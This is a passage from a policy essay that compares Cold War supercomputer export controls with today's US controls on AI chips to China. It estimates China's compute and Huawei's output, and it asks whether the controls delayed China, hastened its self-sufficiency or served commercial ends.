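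A buyer often had to accept monitoring of the installed machine. This could mean 24-hour surveillance, software that logged the computer's activity, or limits on who could use it. The manufacturer's engineers, who serviced the machine, also acted as the "eyes and ears" of the system. These safeguards are more like nuclear inspections than like the present chip rules, because they let a government allow a sale and still restrict what the buyer did with the computer.

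The United States and Japan renegotiated their supercomputer agreement in 1991. They adopted a published performance threshold and gave each other 30 days to review licence applications, a right that no American partner has over AI chips. They also sorted buyers into five groups. They sold to each other without controls, and close allies such as Britain and France faced few. South Korea and Sweden had to submit a safeguards plan, and some other countries also needed a certificate from the importing government. They would generally refuse Iran, whatever safeguards it offered. The White House said the aim was to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and missiles, and states that had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty faced strict conditions. President Bush later told Congress that supercomputers also mattered for code-breaking, strategic defence and anti-submarine warfare.

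Goodman and colleagues judge that computer controls were "effective beyond reasonable expectations" during the Cold War, with few known cases of a target state covertly getting and using a Western supercomputer. They don't estimate how long the controls delayed any target state. The Commerce Department paid for their study, although much of what they later say about its controls is critical.

### India's Cray and the PARAM

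India's weather bureau bought an American supercomputer, a Cray X-MP, in 1986, according to Goodman and colleagues. Safeguards on the machine kept the country's other scientists from using it. Frustrated by these restrictions and by the high price of foreign machines, Indian engineers set out to build their own.

In 1992 India introduced the PARAM 8600, the first supercomputer from a developing country. Its 64 processors had a combined peak speed of 1.5 billion operations per second, nearly eight times the threshold at which the United States and Japan then required safeguards. By 1995 more than 30 PARAM systems were running in India, Canada, France, Germany, Russia and the United Kingdom, making India, which had been a restricted customer, a small supplier outside the controls.

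The controls sped up India's self-sufficiency to some extent. But Indian engineers had built a four-processor machine as early as 1986, and the price of a Cray would have given them a reason to continue even without safeguards. India also learned to assemble a supercomputer without being able to make the chips for one, so it still depended on imports. The PARAM used Intel's i860 processor and the transputer, a chip designed to be linked with others, both of which anyone could buy.

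The PARAM's peak speed also overstates its usefulness, since a program has to be rewritten before it can run efficiently on many processors. India's Centre for Development of Advanced Computing had more than a hundred software developers, and adapting programs to the new machines remained one of its main concerns. Western manufacturers had also begun to sell ordinary servers with many processors. By 1995 these servers had overtaken most, if not all, of the supercomputers built in India, China and Russia, and Goodman and colleagues expected them to become so cheap that building a rival would no longer make financial sense.

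### How the thresholds rose

The servers that outperformed the PARAM also exceeded the performance limits set by the controls. The US government had faced this problem in 1985, when it stopped requiring export licenses for the first personal computers because there were too many to track. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in 1993, an employee challenged him to raise the limit because the company's workstations now exceeded it.

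| Date | Threshold for a supercomputer |
|---|---|
| 1984 | About ten named machines, and new ones above 100 Mflops |
| December 1988 (proposed) | 160 Mflops |
| January 1990 (proposed) | 100, 150 or 300 Mflops, mainly depending on the country |
| 1991 | 195 Mtops |
| February 1994 | 1,500 Mtops |

An Mtops is a million theoretical operations per second and roughly equals an Mflops, though it also counts other kinds of calculation. The export-control threshold rose nearly eightfold in under three years. The Clinton administration wanted 2,000 Mtops but had to negotiate with Japan, and they settled on 1,500. Within about a year of that change, the US government began another review.

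Goodman and colleagues did their study for this review. They argued that a control on computers makes sense only if three premises hold:

1. Some important military problems cannot be solved, or can be solved only badly, without a very powerful computer.
2. Hostile or worrying states have the scientific and military ability to work on those problems.
3. Governments can actually control the computers.

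To test the third premise, they looked at a machine's size, age and price, how many the maker had sold, whether it sold them directly or through dealers, and how easily an owner could add processors. A manufacturer can keep track of a dozen room-sized machines that its own staff install, but not tens of thousands of workstations sold through dealers. Companies' estimates of the number of machines at which tracking became difficult ranged from about 200 to several thousand. A model usually became impossible to control about two years after it first shipped, once a second-hand market had developed.

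The lower limit for any sensible threshold is the power of the best computer that a target state can get anyway, either by making it or because nobody can control its sale. The upper limit is the power needed for the least demanding military task still out of the state's reach. In mid-1995 the lower limit was 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops, about three times the official threshold, so the government was still requiring licenses for many computers that it could not control. One group of military research tasks needed at least about 7,000 Mtops, and a group of battlefield uses needed at least about 10,000. A threshold between 5,000 and 7,000 would therefore have worked, but not for long. Goodman and colleagues expected the lower limit to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. Computers powerful enough to design a nuclear weapon that would explode were already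 beyond control.

Clusters of linked workstations made the problem worse. For many tasks, about 16 linked workstations could match a more tightly integrated machine, and the software to coordinate them was free. Clusters were poor at weather prediction and other problems whose parts have to exchange data constantly, because the connections between workstations were 10 to 100 times worse than those inside a supercomputer, so Goodman and colleagues based their lower limit on servers rather than clusters. But the Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* later defined a high-performance computer as either a single machine or a cluster of easily available workstations or personal computers.

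*Building on the Basics* was much of the basis for the looser policy that Clinton announced in October 1995, and for another renegotiation with Japan. GAO, the audit office of Congress, says the change removed licence requirements for groups of countries up to set performance levels. It also reports the study's warning that trying to control weaker computers would become "increasingly ineffectual" and harm the credibility of export controls. Goodman and Wolcott then tested the premises again with Patrick Homer. The Commerce Department summed up one of their findings by saying that technology was evolving "at an astounding rate".

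### The same test for AI chips

AI chips are harder to control than a 1995 supercomputer on several of these measures. Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's B300 at roughly $40,000 and Nvidia's 2025 sales at 4.5 million chips, a thousand times the highest estimate of what a manufacturer could track in 1995. The chips reach users through server makers and cloud companies. They are also designed to be combined, and Goodman and colleagues warned that controls could collapse if the industry moved to building blocks that customers could join together.

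Other features of AI chips favour the controls. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips in one system, and a site of that size is hard to hide. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the compute behind the most notable models has grown about fourfold each year since 2010, so a threshold that no longer matters for last year's models may still matter for next year's. Supercomputers also lost their lead because the much larger market for workstations and personal computers paid for better processors. AI chips now have a huge market themselves, so a cheaper mass-market device is less likely to overtake them.

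The lower limit depends on what China can make for itself. Huawei's Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is

1,000 × 8 = 8,000

or about half that of an H100. By the 1995 method, a licence threshold below 8,000 covers chips of a quality that China already produces. But that method assumed that one machine was enough for the job. For AI the quantity matters as much, and American law recognises this. As the Institute for Progress explains, a control loses its justification through foreign availability only if the buyer can get comparable items in "sufficient quantities". In early 2025 the institute's researchers judged that Huawei could not supply enough.

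### Counting China's compute

No government publishes a reliable count of the AI chips that Chinese companies use. The most detailed public estimate is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from early 2026, which adds up every source of supply in H100-equivalents.

| Source | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Diverted chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
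| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14 per cent of the world's AI compute at the time. A colleague of the author separately estimated it from the compute that Chinese models would need for training and for serving customers, and got nearly the same number. The agreement is reassuring, but the ranges are wide enough that it could be luck.

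Published estimates of China's share of AI compute differ partly because they count different things. Without the chips rented abroad, ChinaTalk's count falls to 1.8 million, or 9 per cent of the world total. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a similar figure, estimating from customs records and Chinese production data that about 10 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in China and 72 per cent in the United States. Epoch AI's lower figure of 5 per cent leaves out diverted chips. Official Chinese numbers are also hard to interpret. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) quotes a national capacity of 788 exaflops in June 2025, which would equal about 800,000 H100s if all of it were comparable hardware.

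The first widely used estimate, from the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), was that around 140,000 chips were diverted to China in 2024. Depending on the true number, diverted chips made up between 1 and 40 per cent of the training capacity that China added that year. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of all AI compute in China.

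Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases to get about 530,000. It also estimated how many sellers there were in China's grey market and how much each sold, which gives about 700,000. The figure depends heavily on a guess at what share of diversion comes to light, for which Epoch AI uses a range from 10 to 80 per cent.

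The three estimates overlap, but they are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on the CNAS model. Trade statistics offer a more independent check. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of diverted chips, though trade records also differ for reasons unrelated to diversion.

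The Institute for Progress expects capacity rented abroad to make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026, according to Singh in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. ChinaTalk's central estimate implies that the share was already 36 per cent in early 2026. Its author assigned a plausible range to each foreign cluster that Chinese companies are known or thought to use, then allowed for undiscovered ones. He calls the result "the mother of all uncertainties". The big American cloud companies would not tell him how much of their capacity Chinese customers use. King (2026) calculates in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that even a modest share of that capacity could raise China's AI compute by more than 60 per cent.

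A ChinaTalk article expresses doubt that Chinese developers can use these distant machines for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data. A reader objected, probably correctly, that the delay doesn't prevent this. The chips in a training run have to communicate quickly with one another, but they can all be in the same building in Malaysia while the developer is in Beijing. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle. If the reader is right, American chip controls had a very large gap until November 2026, and estimates from before then are a poor guide to how well the new limit on renting will work.

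### What Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia's output for 2026 is about 5.9 million, and each of its chips is much more powerful. In computing power, Huawei will produce the equivalent of 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips and Nvidia the equivalent of 23 million. Huawei's output is therefore less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and at most about 6 per cent within the margins of error.

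Even this small output relies on foreign parts. Technicians who took apart Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, found processors made by TSMC and high-bandwidth memory from South Korea. Some of these parts came from stockpiles. The Institute for Progress reports that news of the American memory controls leaked almost six months before they took effect in December 2024, which gave Huawei time to buy a year's supply. Of the 1.5 million chips expected in 2026, about 510,000 will use high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or obtained through diversion, only about 240,000 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and the other 750,000 will use slower memory. If Huawei had to rely on only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

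Huawei's AI chips are about four years behind Nvidia's. The Ascend 950 is roughly half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. SMIC, which manufactures for Huawei, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half the density of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. SMIC would need more advanced lithography machines to increase that density much further. The prototype light source that a Chinese company showed in October 2026 is only one part of such a machine, and Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce its own advanced lithography tools until after 2030.

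TechCentral reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said there is "no need to worry" about the restrictions because Huawei can match its competitors by linking many chips together. Huawei's CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack joins 72. By ChinaTalk's conversion rates, 384 of Huawei's 910C chips would equal about 295 Nvidia H100s, and 72 of Nvidia's B200s would equal about 180. But Huawei is short of chips, and its system uses more than five times as many as Nvidia's.

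Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia gives some idea of the gap between Chinese and American data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7 per cent of that of the largest American site. The world's largest site had about 80,000 in August 2024, according to Epoch AI, so Horinger is a little over two years behind. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will grow to 141,000 by early 2028. If the largest site's capacity keeps doubling every seven months, Horinger will by then have about 3 per cent of that site's capacity.

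The consultancy Futurum predicts in *Escape Velocity* that China will catch up in ordinary memory by 2027, and in AI processors and an advanced generation of high-bandwidth memory by about 2028. It notes that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.73 billion at the end of 2025. This growth shows strong demand, but a good part of the revenue came from chips with Taiwanese processors and Korean memory, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese factories can produce on their own.

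### How far Chinese models trail

Chinese models are closer to the American frontier than Chinese chips are. The Beijing developer Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Singh reports that people in the industry saw it as a major step towards closing the gap between open-weight models and the best proprietary ones. In September it scored 44 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 58 for the leading American model. Index scores can't be converted into how many months one model is behind another, and a model that does well on published tests may do less well in ordinary use. The commercial gap is much wider. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

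The Institute for Progress reports that DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models, released in December 2024 and January 2025, largely on Nvidia chips designed to fall just below the American limits, and that one of these chips was on sale in China for almost seven months before BIS blocked it. The episode showed that the controls had been badly drawn and slow to catch up. The models used to be the standard evidence that chip controls had failed, but they could not show what DeepSeek would have done without those chips.

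DeepSeek tried to train its next model with Huawei chips, which delayed the model, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. When DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, the company said it had optimised the model for Huawei's chips, and Reuters reported that DeepSeek had used them for some of the training. But Cunningham points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that "training" can mean the expensive first stage, in which a model learns from trillions of words, or the cheaper adjustments that come later. Huawei did not specify which stage it meant.

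DeepSeek plans to use the Ascend 950 as the main platform for training V5 in 2027. Singh reports that other large Chinese companies still train mostly with Nvidia's software. In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bans from sale to China. His claim rests on his own research, which he published on social media. If he is right, the quality of these models is evidence of how well Chinese engineers use American chips, but little evidence of whether they could manage without them.

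Chinese developers have mostly described a shortage of chips. DeepSeek's chief executive has complained about the bans, and Moonshot's recent experience fits that complaint. After Kimi K3 came out, Moonshot neared the limit of its servers and stopped taking new subscribers while it added capacity, according to Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. Companies that sell chips are more optimistic. In August 2025, a Huawei executive claimed that domestic chip firms had largely overcome the American curbs, as reported in Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Each side has an interest in its account, since developers want more chips and Huawei wants customers to trust its own.

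### Time bought or self-sufficiency hastened

The evidence that controls have made compute scarcer in China is fairly good. Perhaps the best sign is the price of diverted chips, which Epoch AI notes can sell in China for one and a half to two times what the manufacturer charges. Buyers would not pay that if they could easily get an equivalent. Together with the delay at DeepSeek and Huawei's shortage of memory chips, this makes it hard to believe the controls have had no effect.

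The length of the delay is much harder to estimate, because the controls are not the only cause of the shortage. Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives that limited access to capital, as well as to compute, constrains Chinese AI companies. Beijing has also restricted supply. According to the Institute for Progress, Washington again allowed sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, in July 2025, but Chinese regulators then banned companies from buying it, apparently to help domestic manufacturers.

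A rough calculation shows what we would need to know. Suppose that the world's AI compute doubles every seven months whatever China does, and that China holds a steady share of it. Then controls that lower the share delay the date at which China reaches any given amount of compute by

7 months × log₂ (share without controls ÷ actual share)

If China now has 10 per cent and would have had 20 without controls, the delay is seven months, or about eleven if it would have had 30. Nobody knows what its share would have been, but the formula suggests that controls would have had to cut it very deeply to delay China's compute growth by several years.

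This kind of delay holds back a rival at the frontier without keeping any particular capability from it. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 2.8 million H100s could repeat the training of GPT-4 in about five hours. The real chips are scattered and of different kinds, so they could never work together like this, but compute on that scale is far more than China needs for any model that seemed alarming a few years ago. So far, then, the controls have served to protect a lead over China. Almost no one has studied their effect on smaller states and terrorist groups, the usual targets of nonproliferation.

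On the demand side, controls have hastened Chinese self-sufficiency. Chinese companies that would have preferred Nvidia now buy from Huawei, which gains revenue and customers whose engineers report faults. Epoch AI found that in the year to January 2026 Huawei overtook Nvidia, at least on paper, as the main source of AI computing power in China. According to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to be used for training. But it adds that China had been developing its own chips for years before the AI boom, and some of this would have happened anyway.

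On the supply side, controls have worked in the opposite direction. India could build the PARAM because anyone could buy the processors, but China cannot freely buy the equivalent inputs for its chip industry, EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* concludes that the controls on chipmaking equipment make large-scale chip production more expensive for China, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips when they can get them. A ban on chips alone would probably have helped Huawei more than it hurt China, but combined with controls on tools and memory, the ban has given Huawei more customers than it can supply.

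The evidence so far better supports the claim that controls delayed their targets, though probably by less than defenders of the controls suggest. This assessment could change if Chinese memory makers catch up by 2028, as Futurum expects. The controls would then have caused a delay of a few years, but might also have led a competitor to emerge sooner than it would have without them.

The most useful evidence for deciding between the two claims would be which chips Chinese developers choose when they are free to buy from either Nvidia or Huawei. The United States has considered applications to export Nvidia's H200 since January 2026, so Beijing could create this test by lifting its own import restrictions. If developers went back to Nvidia, Huawei's growth would look like a temporary effect of scarcity. If they stayed with Huawei, the controls would have helped to create a lasting rival.

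It would also help to take apart each new Ascend chip and count how many Huawei makes entirely from Chinese parts, since shipment totals don't separate these from chips made with stockpiled foreign parts. Researchers could compare Chinese investment in chipmaking tools before and after October 2022 to see whether the controls changed an existing trend, and a comparison with an industry that faced no controls would make the result more reliable. Developers could disclose which chips they used for each stage of training. Cloud companies know how much capacity they rent to Chinese customers, and BIS will now receive some of that information through licence applications. If BIS published even the totals, the largest and least certain entry in ChinaTalk's table would no longer depend on a simulation.

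## Have members used controls for commercial gain?

A control that delays a dangerous programme may also bring orders to companies in the states that impose it, so a company's gain is weak evidence that its government acted for commercial reasons. The evidence is better if a rule does something safety does not require, or if a government blocks an ally's sale and then lets its own company make a similar one. COCOM's European and Japanese members often accused Washington of the second.

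### Exceptions in COCOM

The complaint was that American officials held up allied sales on security grounds while asking COCOM to approve American ones. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter in a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, gives the number of exceptions the committee approved.

| Period | All members | United States | Other members | US share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
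| 1971–75 | 4,423 | 2,178 | 2,245 | 49% |
| 1976 | 884 | 432 | 452 | 49% |
| 1977 | 886 | 358 | 528 | 40% |
| 1978 | 1,035 | 500 | 535 | 48% |

In 1978 the United States received almost as many exceptions as the other 14 members combined. Exceptions totaled roughly 900 to 1,000 a year, well below the thousands that Lind and Mastanduno report for the same decade. The value of approved sales rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, in figures not adjusted for inflation.

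The American share has an innocent explanation. Computers were among the most common items on the embargo list, and American companies were the preferred or only supplier of many of them, so the United States would have led the table even if the committee had treated every member alike. Proving the allies' charge would require knowing how often each country's requests failed, and whether American firms then took orders that Washington had stopped an ally from filling. Each American request also needed the consent of the other 14 members. Lind and Mastanduno write that as Washington requested more exceptions, the other members did too, which suggests that they responded with requests of their own rather than refusals.

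In the 1950s exceptions had served another purpose by letting allies make some sales without losing American aid. An American statute of 1951, the Battle Act, threatened to end aid to any country that shipped embargoed goods to the communist bloc, but if COCOM approved a sale as an exception, the president could cite the approval as grounds for continuing the aid. The aid gave allies a strong reason to cooperate. In 1949 Western Europe received almost $6.3 billion from the United States, over three times its total trade with Eastern Europe, and that trade did not exceed American aid until 1955. Washington would have given most of this money anyway, to rebuild Europe and then to arm it, but the aid worked much like a cartel's payments to members who give up sales.

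The allies had a stronger case in the pipeline dispute of 1982. While Washington was trying to stop European companies from supplying the Soviet gas pipeline, American farmers were selling wheat to the Soviet Union, which the British considered a double standard. Reagan's officials answered that grain sales drained Moscow of hard currency, whereas gas exports would earn it more and make Europe dependent on Soviet energy. That argument is coherent, but Reagan's campaign promise to farmers to end the grain embargo probably explains the sales better. The pipeline sanctions did not favour American manufacturers, though. Caterpillar lost an order for pipelaying machines to its Japanese competitor Komatsu.

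The estimated cost of controls to American industry is also evidence against a commercial motive. In *Balancing the National Interest* (1987), the US National Academies estimated that controls cost the American economy $9.3 billion and about 188,000 jobs in 1985. Lost sales to other Western countries made up $5.9 billion of this, because customers who found American licences slow or unpredictable could buy elsewhere. Lost trade with the Soviet bloc accounted for much less of the cost. Export tables from the National Academies show that the bloc bought under $1 billion of American high-technology goods in 1980, while COCOM members other than Canada bought about $21 billion. The tables also imply that the $9.3 billion equalled about 14 per cent of American high-technology exports in 1985.

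The estimate drew partly on a survey of companies, which wanted looser controls and so had a reason to report large losses. But even half the amount would be hard to explain if the policy was meant to win markets. American satellite makers also lost market share after COCOM closed, falling from 63 per cent of the world market in 1998 to 41 per cent in 2005. Lind and Mastanduno attribute the decline to export restrictions that encouraged foreign manufacturers to remove American parts from their designs.

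The governments that complained had commercial interests too. According to the National Academies, much of Europe, especially Germany, saw the East as a potential market around 1990. Commercial interests in COCOM therefore mostly favored a looser embargo. Washington may well have blocked particular allied sales to help American firms, but the overall pattern fits a security policy that every member compromised for the sake of trade.

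### Rocket engines for India

In January 1991 the Soviet space agency Glavkosmos agreed to sell India's space agency, ISRO, cryogenic rocket engines and the technology to make them. These engines burn liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, which must be kept extremely cold, and help rockets lift heavy satellites into high orbits. In May 1992 the United States imposed two years of sanctions on both agencies under its 1990 missile law.

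American officials defended the sanctions as a way to limit the spread of missiles. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime had agreed never to transfer the means of producing a Category I item, which the Soviet contract covered. India had also used a motor from an earlier satellite launcher in its Agni missile, first tested in 1989, so the worry that its space programme would help its missile programme had some basis.

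Indian and Russian officials replied that cryogenic engines are badly suited to weapons. The fuel boils away, so crews have to load it shortly before launch, and India already had solid-fuel rockets that were far more useful for missiles. Critics in India suspected that Washington was protecting the Western companies that dominated the satellite-launch market. They pointed out that the American company General Dynamics and Europe's Arianespace had offered India engines at higher prices. The critics could reasonably ask why Washington treated a cryogenic engine as a missile problem only when Moscow sold it, although an offer of finished engines would have been easier to defend than one that included production technology.

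The 1993 settlement is more revealing than the arguments. Russia agreed to supply finished engines without the production technology and to follow the missile regime's rules. In return, it gained access to the Western launch market. An agreement that September let Russia launch up to eight commercial satellites into geostationary orbit by the end of 2000. Bids more than 7.5 per cent below Western prices would normally lead to consultations between the two governments.

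A quota and a price floor are standard cartel tools, and both protected Western launch companies from Russia, whose Proton rocket had been flying for decades. India's new launcher did not fly until 2001. A government that cared mainly about its launch industry is unlikely to have let in a proven competitor to keep out an unproven one. Washington was probably using a share of the market to compensate Russia for giving up a sale, much as Senator Ribicoff had wanted to use reactor orders in the 1970s. Some of the benefit went to American industry, because Lockheed had formed a joint venture to sell Proton launches. India bore most of the burden, and did not successfully fly its own cryogenic engine until 2014.

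The missile rule appears to have been the real reason for the sanctions, even though it fitted this engine poorly, and Russia complied in return for commercial advantage. The combined view of supplier groups predicts this kind of bargain.

### The nuclear exemption for India

In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to let its members sell reactors and fuel to India's civilian nuclear programme, although India's military facilities remained outside international inspection. The exemption resulted from an agreement that President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh had announced in 2005. India promised to put 14 of its 22 reactors under permanent safeguards, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, and follow the group's export rules.

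The Bush administration defended the exemption on nonproliferation grounds. It argued that India was not going to give up its weapons, that it had a good record of not passing on nuclear technology, and that the agreement would at least open more of its reactors to inspectors. Opponents replied that India was short of uranium, and that if it could import fuel for its civilian reactors, it could save its own uranium for bombs. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the members that held out before accepting the exemption under heavy American pressure.

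Washington mainly wanted India as a partner in balancing China. Companies also expected to profit, and American business groups promised Congress that orders and jobs would follow. Russia was so keen to supply India that it had shipped fuel to an Indian power station in 2001 over the objections of most of the group.

The results are evidence against the view that the exemption was an American sales campaign. The exemption applied to every supplier, so Washington could not keep the Indian market for its own companies. Russia built more reactors in India, and Kazakhstan and Canada sold it uranium. More than fifteen years later, no American company had built a reactor there, largely because a 2010 Indian law exposed suppliers to claims after an accident. American officials may have expected more orders than they got, but they had spent three years persuading the other suppliers to open the Indian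 market to everyone, which makes more sense as diplomacy than as trade policy.

Commerce was probably more of a motive for Russia and France, which had reactors to sell. Members of a group that decides by consensus can support the same exemption for different reasons. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and did not get it. The Khan network was a good security reason to refuse, but Pakistan was also a smaller market and less useful against China, so its case does not show which motive mattered most.

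### A share of the sales

In the earlier episodes, governments gained through their companies or alliances, but with AI chips the US government has asked for a share of the money directly.

The practice began with Nvidia's H20 chip. The Trump administration restricted it in April 2025 and reversed itself that summer, reportedly in exchange for looser Chinese controls on critical minerals (Lind and Mastanduno). In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from permitted sales to China. Trump said he had asked for 20 per cent and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had bargained him down. Lawyers doubted the deal was legal because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. It seems to have raised little if any money, partly because China banned purchases of the chip.

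For the more powerful H200, the administration instead collects a 25 per cent import tariff. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) explains that these chips enter the United States as imports because they must go to a testing laboratory there on their way from Taiwan to China.

In its January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security required independent testing in the United States to verify a chip's performance. The test has a security justification, because it could reveal that a chip is faster than its licence allows. The tariff has no such justification, because paying the duty doesn't make a chip any less useful to the Chinese army.

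The tariff could still slow Chinese developers a little. If Nvidia passes all of it on to the buyer, a fixed budget buys a fifth fewer chips (1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8). That would raise rivals' costs in Salop and Scheffman's sense, and the US Treasury would collect the proceeds. Some researchers estimate that the policy would let China buy just under a million H200s. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, the tariff on a million would raise $7.5 billion. But a government that earns money from each sale also has a reason to approve more of them, which is bad for both nonproliferation and a cartel trying to hold back its challengers.

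Officials have also defended the sales on strategic grounds. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued in July 2025 that China should get enough American chips for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology. A dependent China would be easier to influence and slower to develop alternatives. Tang and Tran doubt this is working. To import foreign chips, some companies have reportedly had to buy domestic ones too, in a ratio of 70 domestic to 30 foreign set by Beijing, so the H200 may only help China through a shortage while its own industry grows.

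### American buyers first

In October 2025 the Senate included the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority for AI chips, in its version of the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final text that December. Nvidia had lobbied hard against the act, maintaining that no American customer was short of chips. Microsoft, which stood to benefit as one of the largest buyers of AI chips, supported it. Supporters also argued on security grounds that American developers should not have to wait for chips while companies in a rival state received them.

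Part of the idea survived in the rule that BIS issued a month later. A company that wants to sell H200s to China has to certify that the American supply is sufficient and that making the chips will not take factory capacity away from American customers who want similar or better ones. Tang and Tran add a further condition, that total shipments to China may not exceed 50 per cent of equivalent shipments to users in the United States.

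That ceiling is strange as a nonproliferation measure. If the danger lay in what China could do with a given number of chips, the limit would be a fixed number. Instead, it rises whenever Americans buy more, which protects an American lead by keeping China's legal purchases of such chips to at most half of America's. A lead may be what matters for security in a military rivalry, so the ceiling does not prove a commercial motive. But giving American customers priority benefits them even when their chips have nothing to do with defence.

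### American owners first

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule on rented chips, gives American companies a different kind of advantage. It exempts them from the licences required for Malaysia and the four other countries that BIS considers diversion risks.

Trusted ownership is a plausible reason for the exemption. American authorities can demand records from a parent company in Seattle and prosecute its managers, and the company has a lot to lose. BIS also gets regular reports from the supplier, which are a condition of the exemption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

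Ownership does not fully explain where BIS drew the line, though. Suppose an American and a Japanese cloud company build identical data centres in Malaysia. Only the Japanese company would need a licence for its chips, even though Japan has strict export controls of its own and signed the San Francisco Declaration the day before BIS released the rule. BIS could have offered the exemption to any company from a partner country that filed the same reports and accepted inspections. If BIS approves such licences quickly, the Japanese company will lose little more than some time. If approvals take months, American cloud companies will have a real advantage in some of the fastest-growing markets for data centres.

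The rule's preferences among chip designers fit the security explanation better. They are meant to stop a Chinese company from ordering chips through a front company, which is a risk because processors made by TSMC have already turned up in Huawei's AI chips. Designers from Taiwan and many partner countries can qualify as authorised, so the preferences are not reserved for American companies. American companies may gain from the delays Israeli designers face, but that looks like a by-product of sorting companies by country.

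One exemption is evidence against a commercial reading of the whole rule. BIS lets Chinese companies rent as many chips as they like for systems that only recommend products or content, because it says these "do not pose the same national security threat". Chinese online shops and social media companies compete directly with Amazon and Meta, so a government that only wanted to hold back Chinese competitors would have had no reason to exempt them. The restrictions fall on companies that train and run advanced models, where the military danger and the commercial rivalry are hardest to separate.

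### Purpose, by-product or price

American officials have been fairly open about wanting a lead in advanced chips. In September 2022, shortly before the first broad chip controls, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had to stay as far ahead as possible. He presented this as a military aim, and said export controls could over time "degrade" adversaries' "battlefield capabilities". The November 2026 rule also lists military dangers, including weapons of mass destruction and cyber-espionage.

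After his summit with Xi Jinping in September 2026, President Trump told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead over China at a year or more and said he meant to keep it. He was talking about cooperation on AI in general, not chip licences, and a lead can be military as well as commercial. Still, he gave the lead itself as his reason for not sharing and did not mention any danger from sharing.

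Officials may not separate security motives from commercial ones. Casey observes that since the 2010s some American policymakers have broadened their idea of national security to include economic concerns. On that view, a stronger American cloud industry improves national security, and officials can give a security reason for almost any commercial preference.

In the older clubs, commercial advantage was mainly an inducement to cooperate or a by-product of other decisions. American aid and tolerance of exceptions helped keep allies in COCOM, and a quota of satellite launches helped bring Russia into the missile regime. Russia's reactor sales to India were a by-product of an American strategic decision. None of these episodes shows members creating a control mainly to win sales, and the cost to American exporters makes that purpose unlikely for COCOM.

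The chip controls probably began with a security purpose too, but commercial aims have since shaped the terms of individual licences. The tariff on H200s is the clearest case, since it raises money and does nothing for safety. The priority for American buyers and the exemption for American owners are more ambiguous, because a security argument partly explains each. None of the three can be a concession to keep other members in, because the tariff goes to the US Treasury and the preferences help American companies, sometimes at the expense of Japanese ones.

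## Can a club work with rivals inside it, or without them?

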